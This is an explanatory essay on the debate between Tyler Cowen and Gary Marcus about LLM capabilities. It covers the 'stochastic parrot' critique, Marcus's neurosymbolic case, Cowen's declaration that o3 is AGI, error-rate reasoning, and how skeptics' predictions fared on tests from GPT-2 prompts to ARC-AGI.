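# Tyler Cowen's dispute with Gary Marcus and other skeptics of large language models

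## Who disagrees, and about what

Tyler Cowen, an economist, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, publicly disagree about how capable large language models (LLMs) are and could become. LLMs, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from enormous quantities of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Cowen holds that critics badly underrate them. Marcus, the critic named most often, holds that LLMs are praised for much more than they reliably do. Much of the dispute concerns the phrase "stochastic parrot", which the linguist Emily Bender and three co-authors introduced in 2021 for a program that strings words together without reference to what they mean.

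Cowen teaches at George Mason University and has written the blog Marginal Revolution with his colleague Alex Tabarrok since 2003. His book *The Great Stagnation* (2011) argued that American growth had slowed because the country had used up its easy gains, so his enthusiasm for LLMs is hard to attribute to a habit of praising every new technology. In 2023 he and Tabarrok published a guide to learning and teaching economics with LLMs, which recommended the tools and warned that they make things up.

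Marcus is a professor emeritus at New York University. He has written about neural networks since a 1992 monograph on how children acquire language, founded a machine learning company that Uber bought, and testified to the US Senate on AI oversight. In *A knockout blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he calls it a myth that he dislikes AI. His doubts are about generative AI, which produces text and images.

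### How the systems work

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) defines a language model by its training task, which is to predict the missing or following piece of a given text. In training, software first splits a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. An optimization procedure adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the penalty slightly, and the process repeats on other text. OpenAI's GPT-3, the model Bender and colleagues mainly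 had in mind, had 175 billion parameters and 570 gigabytes of training text.

The program generates text with the same network, but without the penalty. It draws a token according to the probabilities, usually with some randomness (hence "stochastic"), adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats these steps without checking any sentence against the world.

After this training, a network continues text, which is not the same as answering questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its output, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Since 2024 they have also trained "reasoning models", which write out long reasoning before answering a problem. Often a program can check the answer, as with a math exercise or a piece of code. When the answer is right, the training makes the steps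 that led to it more probable. This stage rewards the model for correct results rather than for resembling existing text.

Some models can also use tools. The model writes a request in a fixed format, other software carries it out (a web search, say, or a few lines of code), and the result goes into the text that the model is continuing. A model that multiplies badly can in this way write a program that multiplies exactly. Whether such a combination is still "an LLM", and who can claim its successes, comes up more than once in the dispute.

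### Form without meaning

Most of the 2021 paper concerns the energy that large models use, prejudice in their training data, and the lack of anyone accountable for what they produce. It also argues briefly that a language model has no access to meaning, however well it handles form, because a language pairs forms (sounds or letters) with meanings and the training data contain only forms. Bender and colleagues attribute the apparent coherence of the output to the reader. In their account, people understand one another by working out what a speaker must have intended, and they do this so automatically that they also do it for text with no speaker behind it.

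An earlier paper by Bender and the linguist Alexander Koller, which Elizabeth Weil recounts in a 2023 profile of Bender, illustrates the point with a story about an octopus. Two people on separate islands exchange messages over an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns, and eventually takes over one side of the conversation. It handles small talk well, but when one islander faces a bear and asks for help making a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't send anything useful because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

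Bender and Koller's octopus argument is weak because nobody knew in advance how much a system could learn from text alone. A commenter on *Hunting undead stochastic parrots*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that Bender and Koller thought no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". That prediction failed. If one replies that a correct completion still isn't understanding, the argument no longer predicts what these systems will produce, so it doesn't help an employer or an economist who wants to know what to expect from them.

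The phrase "stochastic parrot" has since spread well beyond the paper. The American Dialect Society made it the AI word of the year for 2023, and, as *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab* notes, AI skeptics in general took it up. *Hunting undead stochastic parrots* counts at least seven claims that people now use the phrase to make. Some are about mechanism, such as that LLMs are mere tables of which word tends to follow which, or that they lack the internal operations that make up reasoning. Another is that their competence is a surface effect of training and will fail on unfamiliar problems. Yet another is about social standing, and holds that reasoning requires being accountable for what one asserts, which a model is not. Evidence could refute the claim about failure on unfamiliar problems, but no engineering result could refute the one about social standing. *Hunting undead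 stochastic parrots* also attributes the word-table claim to the original paper, which seems unfair, since Bender and colleagues distinguish the older word-counting models from the far more capable networks that replaced them.

Two of the original authors returned to the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2026, and they use it slightly differently. Margaret Mitchell, who signed the 2021 paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", published an essay in March titled "No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot". According to *Hunting undead stochastic parrots*, Mitchell still applies the label to LLMs but not to "AI systems", the larger products that contain them. By parroting, she means that a model learns by following text piece by piece and being rewarded for each correct guess, not that it repeats text word for word. She also says the label was meant to stop people from inferring intelligence from fluency. The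 2021 paper supports that last point, since its introduction warns that people read meaning into text that has none.

Bender (2026) concedes less in her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*. She compares today's chatbots with ELIZA, a 1966 program whose users confided in it even though it used simple rules to turn their statements into questions. She writes that LLMs are more complex but fundamentally "only manipulating linguistic form". She explains reports that a model reasons as testers interpreting its repeated output of likely words as reasoning.

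ChatGPT with search and a code interpreter is a system in Mitchell's sense, so her distinction matters to anyone who uses the slogan in an argument about ChatGPT. The writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in a line-by-line reading of the paper's definition, doubts that the additions change much. He grants that a model with access to a live timetable is more useful because it can confirm that a train has left, but the timetable reaches the model as more text. He finds it harder to accept the paper's claim that the output reflects no model of the reader's state of mind, given how much work the industry puts into fitting it to an imagined reader. Both observations look right, and together they suggest that the 2021 definition is a poor guide to usefulness, whatever its merits as an account of meaning.

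### Marcus's argument

Marcus reaches a similar verdict by a different argument. He explained it to Leah Hoffmann in *Not on the Best Path*, a late 2024 interview for the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. Neural networks, he says, approximate functions, and an LLM approximates the function of how people use words. He thinks it does this extremely well, but that approximating a function is different from learning it.

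In an example from 1998, Marcus trained small networks on even numbers in binary notation, using the function f(x) = x, whose output repeats its input. The networks correctly reproduced some even numbers they had not seen before, but failed systematically on odd ones. Every even number in binary ends in 0, so no training example had a 1 in the last place. A child who sees a few cases learns the rule "copy it" and applies it to anything, whereas the networks had fitted the examples without learning a rule.

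Marcus thinks that LLMs have the same fault on a larger scale. They work on problems close to their training data but break down on problems far enough from it. He points to variants of the old puzzle about ferrying people across a river, for which models gave solutions that looked like the textbook answer with absurd steps mixed in. He argues that the models have no real representation of a man or a boat, and more generally no stable model of the world, meaning a record of what exists and how it behaves that stays consistent from one sentence to the next. He thinks this is why models hallucinate, or present false statements as fact, and why they fail to obey instructions such as "don't hallucinate".

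MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (2024) describes an experiment that fits the diagnosis. A transformer, the type of network inside LLMs, gave turn-by-turn driving directions in New York with near-perfect accuracy. Yet it had formed no accurate map of the city, and its performance dropped sharply when the researchers closed some streets. Still, one network trained on routes is weak evidence for a claim about all LLMs. *Hunting undead stochastic parrots* argues against views like Marcus's, citing research that suggests at least some LLMs form partly coherent internal representations of the subjects they deal with. The essay also notes that models now reason at expert level or above in research mathematics.

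In a 2022 exchange with Marcus, which he continued in *Somewhat contra Marcus on AI scaling*, the blogger Scott Alexander observed that later versions of GPT had quickly fixed most of the flaws Marcus had listed. Marcus granted that the odds of a right answer had gone up for any given example, but he saw no reason to think that the underlying lack of "cognitive models of the world" had gone away. His position is coherent, since a bigger stock of examples would also fix individual failures. But it means that no single fixed failure can refute him, and that a new list of failures is weaker evidence for his view than it seems.

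Marcus's remedy is neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit rules, logic or programs. The odd-number case shows the appeal, because a one-line program that returns its input works for every number, including untested ones. Marcus compares the combination to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's two systems of thought, one quick and reflexive like an LLM, the other slow and deliberate like classical AI. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, call it the most promising path to systems that combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning.

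Marcus wants people to program some of the world's rules in by hand, but others who want to go beyond text prediction disagree. Marketplace's *Large language models versus world models* (2025) reports that Yann LeCun, the former head of AI research at Meta, and several other groups are building "world models", systems meant to capture how the physical world behaves. Scientific American reports that LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, told the magazine's reporter that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake". He cites what he calls the bitter lesson, that over the history of AI, general methods with more computing power have beaten human knowledge that researchers built in.

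Marcus argues in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) that two of that year's leading models support his position, because they do better when they can run code, and code is symbolic. He has a point, but if an LLM that writes and runs a program counts as neurosymbolic, then almost every current chatbot does, and Cowen and Marcus can each cite the same success as evidence for his own view.

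### Four claims under one name

"LLMs are overrated" can mean that they understand nothing, that they are unreliable, or that their effect on the economy will be small. It can also mean that their progress will stall short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any cognitive task a human can. People slide from one of these claims to another, often within a paragraph, which is misleading because some can be true while others are false. Suppose a bookkeeper is certain that her chatbot understands nothing about tax, and she finds a mistake in every tenth letter it drafts. Writing a letter takes her ten minutes and checking one takes two, so she saves more than five hours on forty letters. She accepts that the chatbot understands nothing and needs supervision, but she doesn't accept that it makes no difference to her business.

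Bender and Marcus both deny that large language models understand, but they disagree about whether thinking is a kind of computation. Marcus thinks a machine with the right structure could understand, and has described the brain as a biological computer. Bender quotes that description as an example of the error she is attacking, treating thought as the kind of thing computers do. Cowen mostly avoids the philosophical question and judges the models by their answers. He rejects "stochastic parrot" as a guide to what they can do, but that does not commit him to any theory of what goes on inside them.

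Marcus's main objection to large language models is that they are unreliable. Bender goes further, at least in speech. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'* reports that she told an audience that when an LLM's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared the models to a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy. Taken literally, that cannot be right, since a toy with twenty stock replies does not consistently get arithmetic right. The claim in her encyclopedia article, that vendors have not shown their systems to be reliable, is much easier to defend. Cowen admits that the models make mistakes but thinks Marcus gives those mistakes too much weight.

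Cowen and Marcus contradict each other about AGI. Marcus (2025) wrote in February, in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, that "pure scaling", the policy of adding data and computing power to the same kind of model, had failed to produce AGI after an investment of roughly half a trillion dollars. Two months later, Cowen declared that OpenAI's o3 was already AGI. Marcus thinks AGI is possible but needs a different design. Bender rejects the question of when LLMs will reach AGI, because she considers "intelligence" too ill-defined to serve as a target and treats the pursuit of AGI as an ideology.

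The economic claim divides them least clearly. Around 2023 Marcus argued that if nobody can fix hallucinations, generative AI probably won't earn a trillion dollars a year, and then it probably won't have the impact people expect. That may not follow, because, as the bookkeeper example shows, an unreliable tool can still be worth using where its output is easy to check. Bender, with the sociologist Alex Hanna, published an article in December 2025 whose Japanese title, as Bender's *Media* page gives it, says that the productivity gains from AI will end as an illusion. She accepts that AI will have effects but disputes its benefits. Her encyclopedia article records $252.3 billion of worldwide investment in 2024, and describes translators who lost work and were offered worse-paid jobs correcting machine output.

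Cowen does not believe AI will cause explosive economic growth. In early 2025 he expected it to add about half a percentage point to annual growth, because hospitals, schools and governments are slow to change however capable the software becomes. Many people in the AI industry would consider that a skeptical estimate, but over thirty years it would leave an economy about 16 percent larger than it would otherwise have been.

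## What Cowen has said about the skeptics, and how Marcus answered

In Marginal Revolution's *Claude 3 Opus and AGI* (2024), a March 2024 post about a new model from Anthropic, Cowen wrote that people like Marcus would be reluctant to admit that AGI had arrived, because they had been "crapping on the capabilities for years". He said that people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe would also be reluctant, because no catastrophe was in sight. In his view, both positions revealed more about the commentators' temperaments than about the model. Even if this claim about motives is true, it does not answer Marcus's objections.

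The post also makes a better argument, based on a historical test. Cowen thinks AGI is poorly defined (a system that can't dribble a basketball isn't fully general), so he asked whether people in 2019 would have thought Claude 3 Opus was AGI. He thought they would, and concluded that "in that sense we have AGI right now". He ended with a mock retraction, declaring that the people of 2019 were morons whom any AI could impress by explaining a joke. His target was critics who raise their standards whenever a model meets them. But he quoted nobody who had set a standard in 2019 and later changed it, and his test measures a first impression, which was also strong for ELIZA.

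Eleven months later Cowen made a claim about OpenAI's Deep Research that Marcus would hold against him. The tool searches for sources for several minutes and then writes a long report. In Marginal Revolution's *Deep Research* (2025), Cowen wrote that he had used it to produce a number of ten-page papers, all outstanding. He compared their quality to what a good PhD-level research assistant would bring back after a week or two, or maybe more, and said Deep Research took five or six minutes. He added that "it does not seem to make errors", and credited o3, the reasoning model it uses. His example was a paper on David Ricardo's theory of rent, which he judged better than other online sources and used in his class on the history of economic thought. He saw no signs of originality yet, and said the tool sometimes stopped halfway and had to be prompted to continue.

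Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, also praised Deep Research. He gave it a disputed question from his own field, about when startups should stop exploring and begin to scale, and in *The End of Search*, a post on One Useful Thing, he described it as "actually working as a researcher". Cowen's Ricardo paper was a good test in that he knows the subject and could catch mistakes, but it was easy for the software because economists have been explaining Ricardo for two centuries. Cowen does not say in his post whether he checked the citations.

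The economist David Henderson did look closely at one of these reports, an analysis of the costs and benefits of the American aid agency USAID that Cowen had linked to. In Econlib's *The Limits of Deep Research*, Henderson objected that the report argued mostly for one side and left out the misspending alleged by the Trump administration's cost-cutters. A reader replied that a good report should leave out false allegations, and that one of the best-known examples had turned out to be State Department money. Henderson found no invented facts, and whether he was right that the report was slanted depends on whom one believes about USAID. He also credited Cowen with listing other sources alongside it.

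Cowen has since been stricter about checking AI output. In *AI is about to expose you* (December 2026), he called many users lazy because they often decline to revise or even check what the AI gives them, which suggests he thinks the output still needs checking.

### The o3 post and the reply

On April 16, 2025, the day OpenAI released o3 to the public, Cowen wrote in *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* on Marginal Revolution, "I think it is AGI, seriously." He told readers to ask the model lots of questions and then ask themselves how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He dismissed benchmarks with "blah blah blah" and suggested that AGI might be like pornography because he knew it when he saw it. He did not expect securities prices to move much, and thought people would take a long time to learn to use the model properly.

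Marcus replied the next day in *OpenAI’s o3 and Tyler Cowen’s Misguided AGI Fantasy*. Cowen had attributed the skeptics' views to their temperament, and Marcus called him an "AI Influencer", someone who praises AI extravagantly to gain influence. Neither claim helps a reader decide what o3 can do, but the rest of Marcus's reply is more useful.

Marcus objects first that Cowen gave no definition of AGI and discussed none of those published by the people who coined the term. He also says Cowen didn't explain why o3 met his standard when earlier models had not. This is the strongest point in the reply, and Cowen's own post from 2024 makes it stronger. By the historical test, AGI had existed since at least Claude 3 Opus, so something else must have made April 16 special, and Cowen didn't say what.

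Marcus's complaint about invented citations goes back to the Deep Research post, which praised the papers without mentioning that LLMs make up references. Marcus says Cowen himself once posted, then deleted, a quotation that ChatGPT had made up and attributed to Francis Bacon. Cowen's 2023 guide with Tabarrok did warn about hallucination, and the listing for his How I Write interview, *Tyler Cowen*, has a chapter headed "Hallucinations are rapidly declining now". But saying that errors are declining is different from saying that a model "does not seem to make errors", and someone deciding whether to check a footnote needs to know the error rate.

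Marcus also says that Cowen attacks only him, as if there were no other critics. He lists Bender, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, among others, along with the economists Daron Acemoglu, Paul Krugman and Brad DeLong. He had made the same complaint about the technology journalist Casey Newton in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, and Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, agreed that Newton had misdescribed both who the skeptics are and what they believe. The complaint matters because these people doubt different things. Evidence that a model reasons well would count against Marcus's view, but it would not refute an economist who expects small effects on output. Cowen does sometimes answer other doubters without naming them. In *Why I do not use LLMs more* (October 2026), he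 told those who fear that LLMs will impoverish people intellectually that using the models keeps leading him away to books and music.

Marcus is the only source for the last two charges. He says that Cowen has several times called him "always wrong" without listing an error, even when Marcus pressed for details, and that Cowen has refused to debate him in public. A LessWrong post, *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, makes a more specific charge, though a commenter there says that Marcus is willing to admit a mistake when the person pointing it out doesn't attack him. "Always wrong" can't be literally true. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, by davegoldblatt, covers 2,218 testable claims from Marcus's newsletter between 2022 and 2026, although a simple count weights safe and bold claims equally.

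Cowen returned to the subject the same day, in Marginal Revolution's *A note on o3 and AGI* (2025). He conceded that o3 did not get everything right and that some questions could trick it, typically ones quite simple for people. He didn't mind if others avoided the word AGI, but he insisted that o3 "wipes the floor with the humans" on a vast array of topics. He gave three questions as examples: why the novelist Roberto Bolaño's prose is so electrifying, why early paintings by David Burliuk cost more than late ones, and how Trump's trade policy would affect Knoxville, Tennessee.

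Mollick took a position between Cowen and Marcus. In a passage that Willison (2025) reproduced on April 20, he writes that he doesn't know whether o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 are AGI, given the trouble with definitions, but that one could credibly call them "Jagged AGI". He means that they are superhuman in enough areas to change how people work and live, but so unreliable that it often takes human expertise to find out where they work. Marcus replied that this was what he had long meant by "pointillistic", his word for a system whose answers depend heavily on the question's exact details and on the training data.

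Within four days, all three had described o3 similarly, as brilliant on some questions and foolish on others. They still disagreed about what to call it and what caused the unevenness. Marcus again attributed the failures to distance from the training data. Mollick writes that the models also perform tasks they were not specifically trained on, which is harder to reconcile with Marcus's description of them as machines for "regurgitation-with-minor-changes".

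### Two ways of judging a model

Cowen's method of asking critics what they used to expect exposes those who have changed their standard without admitting it. For example, a critic might have said in 2019 that a machine would be intelligent once it could explain an unfamiliar joke, but say now that explaining jokes was never the point.

But the method sets no standard for what counts as AGI. Someone who expected AGI to run a company and someone who expected good conversation could ask o3 the same questions, get the same answers and reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that this also lets anyone who has predicted AGI by a certain year declare that year's best model to be AGI. According to TBPN's *Tyler Cowen* (2025), Cowen repeated his declaration in July 2025, arguing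 that AGI already existed by the original definition.

The user also picks the questions. Bolaño, Burliuk and Knoxville are hard topics, and no single person is likely to know all three, so they show the model's breadth. But none of them comes with a set of correct answers to check against, and a reader who knows little about Burliuk would not notice an invented sale price. Cowen is better able than most to catch such an error, since he has talked to the person at the center of the Burliuk market, but his readers have to rely on his judgment.

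Marcus collects examples of language models failing. One clear failure is enough to refute the claim that "it does not seem to make errors", even if he went looking for it, but it doesn't show that a model can't do something, because the model may get the next ten cases right. In an interview by the podcaster Coleman Hughes, which Econlib quotes, Marcus says he thinks almost every failure people write about ends up in the training data. A flaw may then disappear because the model has learned a general skill, or only because it has learned that example, and an outsider can't tell which.

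The best evidence in Marcus's reply is a test by Colin Fraser, another persistent skeptic, because Fraser counted successes as well as failures. He had o3 add fairly large integers, and it was right about 87 percent of the time. Marcus rightly observes that countless other programs would score 100 percent, and an unaided LLM is unsuitable for doing accounts. The figure is more interesting as a proxy for o3's accuracy on work that no calculator can do.

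Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each one right with probability 0.87, and nobody checks its work. If errors are independent, the chance that all ten steps are right is 0.87¹⁰, or about 25 percent. With five steps, it is about 50 percent. Now suppose the task is a single sum, the user can recognize a wrong answer, and the model gets up to three tries. If errors are again independent, the chance that all three tries fail is 0.13³, or about 0.2 percent. Marcus could use the 87 percent figure to argue that o3 is useless and Cowen could use it to argue that o3 is superb, and each would be right about some jobs.

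Errors are probably not independent. If a feature of the sum, such as a long run of carried digits, makes the model fail once, it will tend to fail again on the second try. In the extreme case, the model always gets the same 13 percent of sums wrong, so all three tries fail 13 percent of the time, about sixty times as often as if the errors were independent. When errors cluster like this, success on the long task becomes more likely. If a single quirk in the wording decided whether all ten steps came out right, the chance of success would be 87 percent instead of 25. Marcus thinks failures depend on the details of the prompt, which would produce such clustering. If he is right, rewording the question is probably a better second try than repeating it.

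Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* describes a paper by the economist Joshua Gans that gives another reason to distrust an average. Gans appeals to the inspection paradox. If the gaps between buses alternate between five and fifteen minutes, the average gap is ten, but a passenger who arrives at a random time will land in a fifteen-minute gap three times out of four. Gans argues that users likewise run into an AI's errors in the gaps where they most need help. His example is a legal assistant who trusts a model that handles 95 percent of contracts brilliantly and then gives a confident wrong answer about a routine clause. This is why Mollick's remark about expertise matters. The three-tries calculation assumes that users can recognize a wrong answer, but people often turn to an AI because they can't judge the answer themselves.

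### The argument from history

In March 2026 Cowen published a monograph, *The Marginal Revolution: Rise and Decline, and the Pending AI Revolution*. It is mainly about marginalism, the economist's habit of explaining choices by the value of one more unit of something. In *Tyler Cowen on the state of economics and AI*, Kling quotes Cowen as saying that the ties between empirical economics and this intuitive reasoning "are being cut". The last chapter uses LLMs as a precedent. Cowen writes that the people who built them mostly ignored linguists, philosophers, and the many AI researchers "who insisted neural nets were a dead end". He calls the result "wildly successful", with far better models of language and reasoning than almost anyone had expected.

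Cowen also cites a chess program as an example of top-level play without any understanding of chess. Ordinary chess engines search through possible moves. Google DeepMind trained a transformer on 15 billion positions to judge which were promising without searching, and in fast games it reached a rating of 2895, competitive with the top humans. But it learned from grades that Stockfish, an older kind of program that does search, had given all 15 billion positions. Marcus could therefore cite the same case as support for combining the two approaches.

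Bill Benzon, a literary scholar who also trained in computational linguistics, has criticized the chapter at length on his blog, New Savanna. In *Correcting Cowen’s misleading presentation large language models* (2026), he objects that Cowen never mentions the debate over whether scaling up LLMs will be enough for AGI, although the 2024 post shows that Cowen knows about it. In an earlier post, *The Origins of LLMs* (2026), Benzon says Cowen should at least have mentioned Marcus, LeCun, Mitchell and the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li. Benzon adds that Ilya Sutskever, who worked on the GPT models at OpenAI, no longer believes that pure scaling leads to AGI.

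LeCun is the most awkward omission, because he helped build the foundations of modern neural networks and so belongs to the group that Cowen's history vindicates. According to a notice from NYU (2026), The New York Times reported in January 2026 that he had warned the industry was heading toward a "dead end" by relying so heavily on LLMs. It is reasonable to discount predictions from people who were wrong about neural networks before, but LeCun was right about them. Cowen also considers only a success. Many research programs have ignored expert advice and failed, and nobody can say how much the experts' doubts are worth without counting those failures.

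Benzon also disputes the history, saying that LLMs owe little to the grammarians but do rely on the work of other linguists. He traces the statistical study of language that LLMs draw on to the 1950s, when the linguist J. R. Firth wrote that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". In the 1960s the computer scientist Gerard Salton applied the idea to document retrieval, representing each document and query as a list of numbers and looking for the closest match.

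Benzon's deeper objection is to the word "model". An economist's model is supposed to show what causes what. An LLM turns input into output, and nobody knows in any detail how. "We have purchased performance at the cost of ignorance," Benzon writes, borrowing the thought from the computational linguist Martin Kay. Readers can question an AI version of Cowen's book, and in New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026), Benzon's questions drew the answer that an LLM is "more telescope than Newtonian mechanics", an instrument rather than a theory. That answer is weak evidence of what Cowen thinks, because the program's later answers agreed with nearly everything else Benzon put to it.

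Benzon seems right that Cowen claims too much in writing that people have found new ways of understanding language. But Cowen's dispute with Marcus is mainly about performance, and on that Benzon partly concedes. In New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025), his reply to the second o3 post, Benzon called these systems' abilities spectacular, even after applying a "fanboy discount" to Cowen's report. He had predicted that people would understand how LLMs work before anyone reached AGI, and he admitted that this prediction was wrong if Cowen was right about o3.

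In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, published on September 19, 2026, Tabarrok (2026) quotes the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson at length and without comment. Aaronson describes his position as the skeptical view of 2006 "updated with intellectual honesty for the reality of late 2026". He asks whether, if he had seen the news of the previous few weeks twenty years earlier, he would have agreed that it looked like the beginning of the Singularity, the point at which AI progress runs out of human control or comprehension. He answers "yes, absolutely", and adds that nobody may take such an answer back afterward. He then asks people who haven't changed their minds why not.

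Aaronson's test is Cowen's historical test from 2024 with better evidence. Cowen asked readers to trust their impressions of a conversation, whereas Aaronson points to public events, including AI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem and of dozens of other long-standing open problems in mathematics. Other people can check a proof in a way they can't check Cowen's judgment of an essay on Bolaño. The test still relies on Aaronson's guess about what he would have said in 2006, and its evidence is strongest in mathematics. Aaronson himself calls the change "wildly unevenly distributed" and says he still unloads the dishwasher, so a skeptic who asks how far the same ability extends beyond mathematics isn't changing the standard.

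## How the skeptics' predictions have fared in tests

Marcus has tested language models in public since GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and anyone can repeat his early tests. *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020, reports tests in which he typed the start of a passage and let the model finish it. In GPT-2's completions, two trophies plus another made five, four plates with one cookie each held 24 cookies, and someone who grew up in Hamburg spoke fluent English. GPT-2 scored about 21 percent on a small benchmark Marcus made himself. He concluded that "prediction does not equal understanding" and that it was time to consider investing in other approaches.

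GPT-3, released in the summer of 2020, had over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published six of its failures. In one, GPT-3 has a thirsty person drink cranberry juice with a spoonful of grape juice in it and die. In another, it has a lawyer with a stained suit go to court in a bathing suit. Marcus and Davis compared GPT-3's method to "a massive act of cutting and pasting" and wrote that more data made a model more fluent but not trustworthy.

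In June 2022, Scott Alexander tested a newer version of GPT-3 on nine of the GPT-2 prompts and these six. People sometimes mistakenly cite the fifteen prompts as GPT-3 failures from 2022. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, he credited the model with five to seven of the nine, depending on strictness, and four and a half of the six. He also tried similar prompts to make sure that OpenAI had not simply patched the published ones.

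Davis and Marcus (2022) answered with a better test in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*. They reran their whole 2020 set, including the prompts GPT-3 had originally got right, and found that the success rate had risen only from 45 to 50 percent. The newer model even failed some prompts that the older one had passed. Asked how many frogs are on a log after two of six leave and three join, it answered five, while the older model had correctly answered seven. Alexander could not have noticed this because he had retested only failures. His method also overstates improvement when a model's answers vary from run to run. If an unchanged model gets half of such prompts right, about three of six old failures will come out right when rerun. But eighty prompts are too few to show that progress had stopped, because chance could easily hide an improvement of ten percentage points.

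In 2023, GPT-4 answered all fifteen prompts from the old lists correctly, according to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, a LessWrong post. Some commenters suspected that the prompts were in its training data. One commenter reworded a couple of them and got equally good answers. Another pointed out that the published articles contain GPT-3's wrong answers, so a program that merely pasted text together would have learned the mistakes.

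Marcus had not predicted that those particular prompts would keep working. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, his June 2022 reply to Alexander, he wrote that there had been "zero qualitative change" from GPT-2 to GPT-3. He offered to bet that he and Davis could find many new failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning in a day with GPT-4. Alexander declined because he also expected them to find such failures. He reported in Astral Codex Ten that he had asked a five-year-old Marcus's questions, and that the child got 73 percent right, compared with 63 percent for GPT-3. One child is weak evidence, but the comparison makes it harder to infer from such mistakes that a mind lacks some essential part.

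The psychologist Steven Pinker also defended the lists. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, he doubted that larger models would avoid such blunders, and said that even if they did, it would not show that human language works like GPT. He may be right about human language. He also wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or draft legal briefs except to show off how well it could imitate them, but people soon began using its successors for such tasks.

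### The wall and the diminishing returns

Marcus's best-known forecast is the title of his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus on March 10, 2022. The text is more cautious. He wrote that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns", citing research in which models larger than GPT-3 had stopped improving much on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. That year he also told VentureBeat, in *Elon Musk weighed in on artificial general intelligence*, that things might change in "fifty or even twenty years".

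OpenAI was demonstrating GPT-4 to Bill Gates by August 2022. Marcus gives this date in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, his early 2025 defense of the essay, where he calls GPT-4 "one more huge advance" and says he had been agnostic about how many were left. The original sentence was not outright refuted, because it included the word "perhaps", but as a guide to the next model the essay was wrong within five months.

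Marcus made a more precise claim in December 2024, in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*. He said that skeptics had never denied all gains. Their point, he said, was that current gains were smaller than those of 2020 to 2022, and that adding data and computing power no longer improved models as predictably as before. He noted that Google's Gemini 2 had beaten Gemini 1.5 on one measure by only 35.1 to 34.3. He also admitted that he had been wrong about Winograd schemas (sentences in which working out what a pronoun refers to takes common sense), which AI had beaten sooner than he had imagined.

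A claim that gains are shrinking can be checked against later tests. Two of the most useful come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs puzzles that people find manageable and that a model can't solve by recalling an answer. An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, for instance by filling each closed shape with the color of the nearest dot. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Marcus's small networks failed at a similar task in 1998, when they fitted the even numbers they were trained on without learning the rule, which was to copy the input.

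Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that o3 scored 3 percent. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions, so the player must work out the controls and the goal by trial and error. The ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in March 2026 in the paper *ARC-AGI-3*. At that time, people could solve every game, while the leading models scored under 1 percent. Mowshowitz also reports that eight months later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

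| Test | Earlier result | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3: 3% (May 2025) | GPT-6.2 Astra: 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | leading models: under 1% (March 2026) | GPT-6.2 Astra: 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | none | GPT-6.2 Astra: 100% |

These scores somewhat exaggerate the speed of progress. When a test's puzzles are all about equally hard, scores stay near zero until models can solve puzzles of that difficulty, then jump to near the maximum. Developers also work on raising scores on famous tests. And Marcus can fairly point out that as late as March 2026, the best models failed at a new kind of puzzle that people find easy. But they did so for only a few months, and this record makes it hard to argue that gains after 2024 were small.

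### Proofs that nobody had written

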